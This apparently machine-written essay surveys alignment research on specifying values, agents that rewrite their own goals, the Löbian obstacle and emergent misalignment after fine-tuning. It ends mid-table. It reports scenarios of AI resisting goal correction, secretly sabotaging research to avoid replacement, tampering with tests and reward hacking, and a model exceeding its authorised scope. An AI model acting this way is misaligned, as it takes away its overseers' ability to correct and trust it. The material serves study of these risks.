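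Soares had predicted in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions, so GPT-4's success gave him little reason to change his mind, and he didn't. When Barnett pressed him for a prediction, he proposed another test, in which developers would train a model only on text written up to 1990, or remove everything the AI safety community had written, and then ask it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares didn't expect the upcoming models to invent something like Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should follow what humankind would want if it knew more. If one did, he would count that as some evidence that it could think deeply about the subject, though not as a solution.

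Testing whether a model can describe human values doesn't show whether it acts on them. One participant in the debate asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own. The question is fair, because the claim that a model doesn't care about human values is empty if no observation could count against it. The most useful evidence would come from cases where acting on the stated values would hinder something else the model is working towards, especially when its input suggests that nobody is checking. Researchers might also learn something from the network's internal patterns if they could tell which ones drive its choices.

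Another participant gave a reason to doubt that better understanding makes the right goal more likely. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that a goal's starting probability is proportional to 2^(−*n*), where *n* is the number of bits needed to describe it given everything the model already knows. Suppose also that human values and some rival goal produce equally good behaviour in training. To use invented numbers, if a weak model needs 1,000 bits to describe human values and 990 to describe the rival, the rival is 2^10, or about 1,000, times more likely. A stronger model already contains most of the relevant concepts, so it may need only 100 bits for human values and 90 for the rival. The rival is still about 1,000 times more likely, even though human values have become far easier to describe.

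The result in this model depends on the difference between the two lengths, which better understanding could widen or narrow. Nobody has measured these lengths for real goals in real networks, and real training may not favour simplicity as the model assumes. Still, the calculation shows why Barnett's evidence doesn't settle whether an AI will care, though it gives no reason to think that training would favour the rival goal.

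### Aiming an AI at anything at all

Soares has a more general reason for giving GPT-4's moral judgement little weight. He has long held that most of the alignment problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than deciding what to point it at. In his exchange with Barnett, he estimated that choosing something worth optimising for is less than 20% of the problem. If he is right, even a perfect description of humane values would leave most of the problem unsolved.

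Soares expects the first minds that people build to be a mess of interconnected parts, with no separate goal that the rest of the system serves. Their behavior would ultimately depend on how they reflect on themselves and settle their internal conflicts. People sometimes take his argument to mean that an AI will contain a neat "goal slot" and that the challenge is to put the right goal into it, but he has said that he doesn't mean this. Developers would have to understand minds very well to build one with anything like a goal slot that stayed stable as the mind reflected and resolved its conflicts.

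Soares illustrates this with the problem of designing an AI that maximises the amount of diamond. For him, the problem is to get an AI whose thinking as a whole is directed at this goal, and stays directed at it after the AI has thought about its own goals. People often suggest training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some situations, which he thinks misses the point.

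A discussion of his claim gives the example of an AI that tries to make lots of watery stuff, then learns that water can contain ordinary hydrogen or its heavier form, deuterium. One part of the AI might favour ordinary water and another part heavy water, each undoing the other's work. Or the AI might decide on reflection that it only ever wanted heavy water, or settle on 90% heavy and 10% ordinary. Its developers never chose among these results, and they couldn't have told from its early behaviour which to expect.

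Soares also thinks that an AI would have resolved most of these conflicts by the time it became fully superintelligent, and would then act as if it had a particular goal. That wouldn't help its developers, because the AI would no longer let them change the goal.

If this picture is right, instilling values and preserving them are harder to separate than they look. Developers who train a messy system to act well haven't finished instilling its values, since the system may still change them as it works out what it wants. But Soares explicitly presented the account as a clarification, not an argument, so it is weak evidence that the problem divides this way. People also live with unresolved conflicts between their goals, and becoming more capable may not remove such conflicts.

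### How much of human values an AI needs

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether developers could first learn to aim an AI safely and then choose human values as its target. He called this approach "general alignment plus human values" and contrasted it with "alignment via human values", in which developers aim for human values from the start.

Armstrong's argument begins with a task that Yudkowsky suggested, in which a powerful AI copies a strawberry without doing anything catastrophic. Armstrong thought an AI couldn't be safely aimed at this task without knowing much about what people value. Anything so powerful affects the world, and people want it to avoid large or dangerous effects, but which effects count as large or dangerous depends on human values.

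Suppose the AI calculates that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would move a trivial amount of mass by comparison, but people still wouldn't want the AI to kill everyone to correct the orbits. They are indifferent to some enormous changes and care intensely about some small ones. If the AI gathers its materials with tiny self-copying machines, it also has to decide who, if anyone, may use them afterwards. Armstrong concluded that an AI must learn human values to be safe, including how those values apply in unfamiliar situations, and he suspected that this was almost enough.

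Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that a safe AI would need some information about human values. He thought this conclusion was very weak, because developers get that information with almost no effort. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a great deal of it, and Shah said the model possibly had more than he did. Developers would have to work hard to keep it out. Needing some information about human values doesn't mean that developers must build in all of them, including answers to exotic philosophical cases.

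Shah suggested that an AI could instead act like a well-motivated personal assistant. Armstrong had asked what an AI should do when its actions would determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and either design would put the world in an unfamiliar situation. Shah answered that it should explain the consequences to people and ask which design they want. If their answer would depend on how it phrased the question, it should ask how they want to be consulted. If that also failed, it could choose at random or take an average.

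Armstrong was not convinced. He argued that even making a cup of tea involves trade-offs, and that an AI able to judge which were acceptable would know so much about human preferences that little would remain to be specified. In response, someone else in the discussion suggested that an AI could form a concept of "things people would widely regard as uncontroversial" by watching many videos, and that developers would then motivate it to stay within that concept. More complicated norms would require more videos, but connecting the concept to the AI's motives would take the same work.

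Shah seems to have the stronger argument about knowledge, and models since GPT-3 have added support for it. But the personal assistant in his example is already well-motivated, and developers still have to produce that motivation. Asking people for guidance also protects them only if the AI doesn't steer their answers. His approach reduces what developers must specify, since willingness to consult people is narrower than the whole of human values, but it doesn't settle whether they can instil that willingness.

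### Training on written values

Developers now rely on the model's understanding much as Barnett's argument suggests. Anthropic has its constitution, and OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority in a conflict. Neither company has to define "harm" in code, because a model has learned from pre-training how people use the word.

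A document can describe human values very well and still have little effect on what a model does. Suppose that during training, a model writes answers, a grader compares them with the document, and the model earns a reward when they comply. A model that tends to be honest will earn the reward, but so will one that tends to say whatever the grader accepts. The two behave alike when the grader can spot a lie but may behave very differently when it can't, even though both could recite the document's passage on honesty.

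Developers can measure how well a model follows its document by writing test situations for each part of it and having people or another model judge the responses. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a model that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. A model just under that limit could still fail about 3,000 times in a million similar conversations. The limit applies only to situations like those in the tests. If the judge is a model with the same blind spots as the one being tested, it may also miss failures that occur during testing.

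Asking a model what its document requires tests only its knowledge. A better test gives the model a task that would be easier to finish if it broke a rule, such as a limit on what it is authorised to do. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

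Staying within a limit like this requires much less than acting on humane values, because developers can tell an AI which computers or files it may use without settling a question of moral philosophy. If the model broke a clear limit, its developers specified what they wanted but failed to instil it. If the limit was ambiguous, the specification was partly at fault, and clearer instructions might help. Occasional failures of either kind would be compatible with Barnett's observation that models usually do what people mean. Usually doing what people mean is good enough when a system answers questions for someone who can check the answers. It is much less reassuring when a system works for hours on its own, because a single step outside its limits can do damage before anyone notices.

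## Whether a self-modifying agent keeps its goals

If developers give an AI humane values and it can then rewrite its own code or design its replacement, the AI itself might help keep those values in place. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect their utility functions from change. He called this a drive, meaning that it will appear in systems of any design unless someone deliberately counteracts it.

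### Judging a new goal by the old one

An agent deciding whether to change its goal predicts the outcome and rates it by the goal it has now. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who suggests it burn them instead. If the agent took the suggestion, it would work against what it currently cares about, so it has good reason to refuse.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows that he would then probably kill people, and at present he doesn't want anyone killed. An AI that could rewrite itself to be hostile may likewise not want to.

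People don't always guard their values like this. They go to university or have children knowing that it will change what they care about. Some may value that sort of change, which fits the argument, but many have no settled goal to protect. The argument works best for an agent whose goals are clear and consistent enough for it to rank possible futures.

Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would come to have consistent preferences. Imagine an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up anywhere it likes better. An agent that examined its own design would notice the waste and remove the inconsistency. But it could do so by dropping any one of the three preferences, and each choice would leave it with a different favourite city. The old preferences don't determine which one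 to drop, so an agent could change its values considerably while only trying to make them consistent.

Omohundro also allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for having a different one. It might also take up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it doesn't expect to need. Omohundro thought these two cases unlikely. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, seems the most likely in practice, because advanced AIs may well have rivals. An agent that faces a rival might adopt a desire for revenge and show the rival its new code, since a visible commitment to retaliate deters attack. The agent then changes its goal because doing so serves its present goal.

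### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found conditions under which it fails. In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it does something in the world and also chooses the utility function, or the policy, that it will have at the next step. A policy is a rule that selects an action given everything that has happened so far. The utility function rates each step between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise

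*u*(step 1) + *γ* × *u*(step 2) + *γ*² × *u*(step 3) + …

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Everitt and colleagues measure how well the agent really does by the utility function it started with, which they assume captures what its designers want.

They compare three ways of evaluating the future:

- A hedonistic agent rates each future step by the utility function it will have at the time.
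- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if its current policy would go on choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts that its modified self will choose the later actions.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command in place of a move to replace its utility function with one that rates everything at 1. Suppose each kind of agent will play two games and has a 60% chance of winning each if it tries. A win is worth 1, a loss 0, and both games count equally. The agent can rewrite its utility function during the first game, but if it does, it won't try to win the second game and will lose.

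| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent prefers the rewrite because the new function gives both games the maximum score. The ignorant agent sees no difference because it wrongly expects to play the second game as well as before. Only the realistic agent counts losing the second game against the rewrite.

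Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold in general. A hedonistic agent always does best, by its own measure, if it adopts a utility function that gives every outcome the highest value. An ignorant agent may change itself by accident. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

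The "only if" holds among the designs that Everitt and colleagues consider. An agent can use its current or its future utility function, and it can take account of changes in its behaviour or ignore them. Only one of the four combinations is safe. They think this matters in practice because designers often build AI around reinforcement learning, which can give an agent a hedonistic way of evaluating the future. At worst, such an agent's only goal would be to survive and keep its perfect score, and it could be hard to stop.

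Even a realistic agent preserves only its utility function. The chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won, because the theorem doesn't cover false information from outside. If its designers meant to refine its utility function as it learned, the agent would have reason to turn the learning off. It would also resist people who tried to correct a mistake in its goal, so keeping a goal can conflict with corrigibility.

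### Why an agent can't prove that its successor is trustworthy

A realistic agent has to predict what its modified self will do. If the new version is more intelligent, the agent can't work out all of that version's decisions in advance, so it needs a general reason to trust the new version's judgement.

Suppose an agent presses a button only after it has proved that the button is safe. It proves things with a fixed set of axioms and rules, *T*. It wants to build a successor that uses the same *T* but finds proofs faster. It might try to justify this as follows:

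1. The successor will press a button only if *T* proves that the button is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore every button the successor presses will be safe.

The agent has to prove the second line using only *T*. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this fails. If *T* can prove "if *T* proves a statement, then the statement is true" for a particular statement, *T* can prove the statement itself. So if *T* could prove the second line for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

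The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "If *T* proves *L*, then every button is safe", and suppose *T* can prove that anything it proves about buttons is true.

1. If *T* proves *L*, it can also prove that it does so, because it can check its own proofs. Combining this fact with *L*, it can prove that every button is safe.
2. *T* can follow the reasoning in step 1. It therefore proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves that every button is safe".
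3. *T* also trusts its own proofs about buttons, so it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then every button is safe". But that sentence is *L*.
4. *T* has now proved *L*, and by step 1 it can prove that every button is safe, whatever the buttons do.

An agent that trusted its own proof system in this way would therefore press anything, a problem researchers call the Löbian obstacle. The problem extends beyond mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, also become inconsistent when they allow sentences like *L*. It presents two logics that avoid the problem.

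The agent could use a stronger proof system than its successor. If it adds the axiom "whatever *T* proves is true" to *T*, it can trust a successor that uses plain *T*. But that successor can trust only a system weaker than *T*, and so on. Although the agent is supposed to be improving itself, each generation can prove less than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on this problem in 2013. They wanted "tiling" agents, which can approve successors like themselves in an endless sequence, as identical tiles cover a floor. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), they constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next. The designer chooses a minimum level of proving power at the start, and no agent in either sequence falls below it.

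This shows that endless decline isn't inevitable, though it is far from a design for a working AI. It also qualifies Yudkowsky's ranking of the problems. In 2004 he thought keeping a fixed target through self-modification was fairly straightforward in theory, but in 2013 he was still working on how an agent could approve even an equal successor. However, the obstacle applies most directly to agents that require proof. People trust their own judgement without proving it is sound, and language models don't choose their outputs by searching for proofs either.

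### When a goal's terms stop fitting the world

An agent's goal might lose its meaning even if its wording stays the same, because a utility function rates the situations in the agent's model of the world, and the agent may replace that model as it learns. In 2011, the AI researcher Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and situations that a model contains.

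For example, an AI that looks after hospital patients might start with a model in which each patient is either alive, rated 1, or dead, rated 0. It then learns about comas. Its old utility function has no rating for a comatose patient, so it needs a way to translate the old ratings into the new model.

De Blanc proposed matching situations in the two models by how similarly they behave, but it is hard to decide which behaviour to compare. A comatose patient's heart beats like a conscious patient's, but the patient doesn't answer questions, just as a dead patient doesn't. If the AI compares answers rather than heartbeats, it could treat comatose patients as dead without ever deciding to change its goal. People had a similar problem when ventilators began to keep hearts beating after the brain had died. Their old concept of being alive didn't determine whether these patients were alive, so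 they had to think again about what mattered in it.

This problem doesn't arise in Everitt and colleagues' model, because their utility functions rate sequences of actions and observations. An observation such as "the monitor shows a pulse" remains defined even if the agent's beliefs about the world change. But people care about the patient, and an AI that cared only about the monitor could achieve its goal by tampering with the monitor. A goal about the world avoids that flaw but may need reinterpreting whenever the AI's understanding of the world improves. If specifying the AI's values includes giving it a good way to reinterpret its goal, that also solves part of the problem of preserving those values.

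### Agents that make small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that always chooses the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* instead lets the agent choose any action whose value is within a small amount, *ε*, of the best. The agent still discounts the future, so a large, distant loss may count as a small one today. It can therefore modify itself in a way that eventually ruins its performance and still be within *ε* of the best choice.

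A loss of size *δ* at step *t* counts as only *γ*^(*t*−1) × *δ* at step 1. The agent tolerates losses up to *ε*, so the loss at step *t* can be as large as *ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), up to the most the agent could still achieve. For example, let *ε* be 0.01 and *γ* be 0.9. The agent can then achieve at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from any point onward. The possible loss starts at 0.01, grows to about 0.08 after 20 steps and about 1 after 44, and reaches the full 10 after 66.

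The most an agent can lose through limited knowledge, by contrast, does not grow over time. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it may lose up to 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, which is more than the 0.01 error. The limit also stays constant if the agent has slightly wrong beliefs about the world or discounts the future slightly too fast. Such an agent keeps making the best choices according to its nearly correct values and beliefs, so it has no reason to make itself worse.

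These are worst cases, so an imperfect agent won't necessarily deteriorate this badly. If its designers really cared less about the future, the agent would also lose no more than *ε* overall by their standards. The result is worrying when people care about the distant future but give the agent a discount rate to make its calculations easier. The more reassuring result depends on a utility function that is nearly right in every situation, which Cross doubted anyone could guarantee. The model also leaves out people who notice the decline and correct it.

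### Christiano's case that the problem will solve itself

Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues that researchers needn't treat keeping an agent's goals intact through self-improvement as a separate hard problem. He imagines an agent that shares our values, estimates things as well as we do, and is deciding whether to create another agent. It can estimate how good the future would be if it did, just as it estimates anything else. If its estimates aren't predictably too high or too low, it will be as cautious about the risk as it should be.

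On this view the Löbian obstacle is much less serious. Christiano points out that people trust themselves as far as experience shows them to be reliable, not because of an axiom. They trust a wise colleague in much the same way, treating the colleague's opinion as evidence that further evidence can override. An agent that treats its own judgement this way never has to accept that everything it concludes is true.

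That seems a good answer to the logical problem, but calibration is a stronger requirement than it looks. Christiano says that an agent as good at estimating as people are won't make predictable errors, but people often do, such as underestimating how long projects will take. Choosing between designs makes accuracy harder still. If the agent compares ten equally good designs, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the design that looks best will on average seem better than it is by about one and a half times the typical error. A calibrated agent would correct for this, but it would have to know how large its errors were, and it may have little experience with successors more capable than itself.

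Christiano also assumes that his agent shares our values from the start. This assumption is reasonable if the only question is whether preserving values adds a further difficulty, but it means that we have already specified the right values and instilled them in the agent. If we haven't, the agent will preserve the wrong values just as carefully.

He adds that people can delegate the problem when the need arises, since an AI with human-level ability would be as good as people at judging whether a new system is reliable. He concedes that cautious developers might fall behind competitors who let their systems' values change, and that advance research could save them time, but he doubts it would save much. His argument depends on AI becoming good at checking successors as early as it becomes good at building them. Building may well come first, because people usually find it much harder to tell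 whether a new system has the right values than whether it is faster.

Christiano's other main argument is that there won't be many changes to check. Ten improvements of 30% each would multiply efficiency by about 13.8 (1.3^10), and by then earlier work on the problem will be obsolete. Developers could save up small changes until together they gave a 30% gain, and they would still work at no less than 77% (1/1.3) of the speed they would have had without waiting. The older version could also monitor the new one at work before anyone relied on it.

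Even over a longer period, tens of large steps could cover an enormous range, since 53 improvements of 30% would multiply efficiency by about a million. But making earlier work obsolete doesn't remove the danger for later systems, which will also have to pass on their values and can pass on only the values they received.

The weakest premise is Christiano's view that it would be unusual for a bug to leave a system working almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it aims at. He is probably right about hand-written code, but this kind of failure is familiar in trained networks, and a network like the maze agent that sought red things instead of doors may pass many tests.

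### How small losses add up

If each new version of an agent keeps 99% of what was valuable in the previous version's values, about 90% remains after ten versions (0.99^10) and about 37% after a hundred. The same arithmetic gives the chance that the values survive if each change has an independent 1% chance of destroying them completely. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, a system that survives the first change might survive the rest, so the overall chance of surviving a hundred changes could be close to 99%.

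The calculation also leaves out repair. If a check after every change reversed nine-tenths of the damage, each version would lose only 0.1%.

| Number of changes | Left without checks | Left with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 53 | 59% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

Comparing each version with the original and repairing every difference would be even better, because errors then couldn't build up, just as photocopies don't get steadily worse when each is made from the original. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* similarly contrasts handing information down through generations, which corrupts it, with preserving whole minds that people could later consult about new situations. A stored copy of the first AI could say whether it approved of its tenth successor's plans.

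This helps only if the original can understand what it is judging. A much weaker AI might not follow its successor's plans, and the successor might learn to make them look good. Some errors could also damage the checking itself or come from a blind spot that every version shares. The remaining 0.1% in the table could be errors like these, which more checks of the same kind would miss. Checking against the original will also restore any mistakes the original had.

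### Drift followed by freezing

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 list of his positions, Yudkowsky predicted that if researchers with only a shallow understanding of their AI let it improve itself, it would by default change itself haphazardly at first. Most of the changes would make it more capable, but some might shift its values. Eventually it would become intelligent enough to guarantee that further changes preserved its values, which would then stay fixed permanently.

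The combination is worse than either part alone, because the AI's values drift while it is least able to protect them, and then it protects whatever they have become. On this view, a careful start matters more than skill acquired later. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could make a billion changes to itself in a row without losing the guarantee on its values. If the changes are independent, a 90% chance that the values survive them all requires a failure rate of about one in ten billion per change, so he wanted something close to proof. For fifty-three improvements of the size Christiano describes, the same 90% chance would allow a failure rate of about one in 500 per improvement, which testing might plausibly establish.

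Yudkowsky deliberately stated these positions without arguing for them, and the prediction that values will freeze is open to doubt. The 2011 post *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* objects that a program without explicit goals has no particular reason to stabilise them. People may describe its behaviour as pursuing a goal, but that doesn't mean it contains one to protect. Its values might then keep drifting, or there might never be a moment when they become fixed.

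### Whether an AI would refuse to improve itself

If an AI cares about its goals and can't make sure that an improved version would share them, it has a reason to stay as it is. The law professor Peter Salib develops this argument in detail in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), where he argues that more capable AIs threaten the AIs that create them for the same reasons that they threaten people.

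He considers an AI that can copy its objective function, the formula that training rewards, into its successor. Despite this apparent advantage over human developers, the successor may not share the AI's values, because the AI may not have learned to care about that formula. Suppose training rewarded it for making paper clips, and it came to value bending metal. Its successor, which it trains with the same formula, finds that casting clips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the first AI's standards it is a failure. The first AI can't copy its love of bending either, because nobody knows how to find a learned value among billions of weights.

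Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys. It earned a reward only for opening chests, but in training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk and align a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks recognising the risk is easiest, since most people can follow the argument, while few can advance AI and nobody has solved alignment. If AIs acquire these abilities in order of difficulty, they will see the danger before they can improve themselves, and will then wait until they know how to do so safely. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly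 human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it, giving people time to solve alignment first.

One weakness is that an AI that sees the risk may still do better by taking it. Suppose it can achieve 1 unit of its goal as it is, a successor that shares its goal would achieve 100, and a successor with other goals would achieve nothing. It should build the successor if the chance that the successor will share its goal is above 1%. It has even less to lose if it expects people to replace it soon anyway. Salib notes that AIs would have reason to fear replacement, and suggests that they might secretly sabotage human research to prevent it. Such sabotage would slow AI progress, but it would be worrying in itself.

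People can also improve AI whether or not the AI would choose it. For example, Claude already helps produce training data for later versions, and it doesn't have to decide to improve itself for this to happen.

Salib's argument and Omohundro's both assume an agent that judges the future by its present goals, so the AIs most likely to hold back from improving themselves are those that care most about keeping their goals. An ignorant agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, wouldn't foresee that its goals could change, and a hedonistic one wouldn't mind if they did. If some AIs refuse to improve themselves until they can do so without changing their goals, and others don't, the fastest to improve may be the worst at preserving their values.

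## How the values of trained models change under further training

Omohundro's and Salib's arguments are about AIs that decide for themselves whether to change. Developers make that decision for current language models and often retrain them, so experiments can test what further training does to a model's values.

These experiments measure values only indirectly, by classifying a model's answers to questions or counting how often it misbehaves on tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared the scores of OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on a large set of such tests. The average correlation between two tests was only about 0.11, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models identically. They note that this is higher than chance would produce, so the tests may partly reflect general tendencies in each model.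 But the correlation is low enough that a change on one test is weak evidence about a model's values in general.

### What ordinary post-training changes

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small open models through post-training: Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion. At regular points in training, each model gave five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and reported 92% agreement.

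They define drift magnitude as the change in the average probability of a stance over a stage of training, so if support for immigration rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the magnitude is 0.15. Drift time is the share of that stage's training steps the stance takes to come close to its highest or lowest point.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed stances quickly. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and nearly peaked within the first 9% of training. The same model became more supportive by 0.15 when trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. Nobody compiled either collection to teach opinions, but about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. WildChat's neutrality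 is probably due to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers and tended to avoid taking sides.

The next stage, preference training, teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. On two widely used datasets, it mostly left the stances where fine-tuning had put them. Bhatia and colleagues call the remaining change minimal, which seems too strong for some of their results, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually differed in style rather than opinion, which they suspected was why the stances changed so little. So they had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write two opposing answers to each of 9,453 prompts, and trained the small Llama model to prefer the supportive ones.

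The effect depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from the preference pairs, support for immigration shifted by 0.53. With SimPO, a related method that stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin, it shifted by 0.15. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) produced no shift, probably because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. Weakening that penalty allowed more drift. Developers can therefore protect a model's existing stances through the training method, even when the training data favour different ones.

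A model that turns neutral on immigration may only have learned to keep opinions out of its answers, without any change in its values. These models are also far smaller than the ones most people use. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* studied two large models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It compared the production versions with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning after pre-training, without the later stages. The tests included moral dilemmas, harmful requests, a programming task that invited cheating and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two versions behaved similarly on all of them.

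That is good evidence of stability, because large-scale reinforcement learning could have changed a great deal. But the researchers don't claim that it holds for other model families, and OpenAI's results show that the later stage can matter. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility. The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests it hadn't trained on, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The gains disappeared when they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. Together with the DPO result, this suggests that the stage of training matters less than whether its data and rewards favour some values over others.

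### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow task can also change its behaviour on seemingly unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its answers to other questions included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and a suggestion that someone tired of her husband hire a hitman. Another model classified 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The figure was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model. Weaker models hardly showed the effect, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment.

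Betley and colleagues ran several controls. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class, so the flaws in the code can't explain the misalignment on their own. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention the answers seem to express matters. A helper who secretly gives people insecure code is malicious, and a model that learns to imitate one may learn the malice too.

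Findings about the networks' internal activity fit this explanation. According to Betley and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity associated with a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then became active in response to unrelated questions.

Betley and colleagues describe the misaligned behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model has adopted evil as its goal. The models usually still refused openly harmful requests, and they gave misaligned answers more often when they had to reply in a code-like format. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found the misalignment broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would draw misaligned answers,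 so some of the pattern comes from what the model was already like.

Insecure code is an artificial example, since few developers would choose to train on it. Reward hacking is more of a concern because it can happen by accident. A model hacks its reward when it uses a loophole to earn a high score without doing the task, such as altering a test so that bad code passes. In an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025), cited by Betley and colleagues, training models to exploit loopholes in harmless tasks led to emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite work from Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) as evidence that narrow misbehaviour can spread, with effects including deception and sabotage of safety research. If so, a scoring fault in a programming task could change how a model behaves towards people, and its developers might look for the damage only in the code it writes.

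Stopping training early doesn't seem to be a simple remedy. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights after every ten steps of training. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their general behaviour after about 40 steps, but those trained on insecure code were still getting better at the coding task. There was no obvious point at which a developer could stop and keep the new skill without the side effect.

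These results measure behaviour on a small set of questions, and Betley and colleagues say the tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are also no longer current. But other researchers have found the effect in many model families, usually more strongly in larger models, so there is little reason to expect that it has gone away.

### Repair and resistance

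Emergent misalignment seems easier to reverse than to foresee. Betley and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues greatly reduced it by training further on a fairly small number of good examples, even when the examples came from a different narrow subject. Mixing good examples into the original data also helped, since the wider misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code was insecure. A developer whose data contain a small share of bad examples may therefore be fairly safe from this effect.

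Another kind of repair leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests this on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. They then pushed its activity in a direction associated with honesty, which they had found in the model before fine-tuning it.

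| Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers | Average alignment (out of 100) | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before harmful training | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After harmful training | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| With one steering method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| With another steering method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

The old honesty direction still worked after the harmful training, so that training had not scrambled the model's internal representation of honesty. Steering made the model more honest than it had been originally, but at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. Restoring honesty did not bring back the model's other values. The changes from the harmful training also remain in the weights, so the misalignment presumably returns if the steering is turned off.

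It would be better to prevent the damage. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One had already gone through their reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, and the other had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without beneficial training | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
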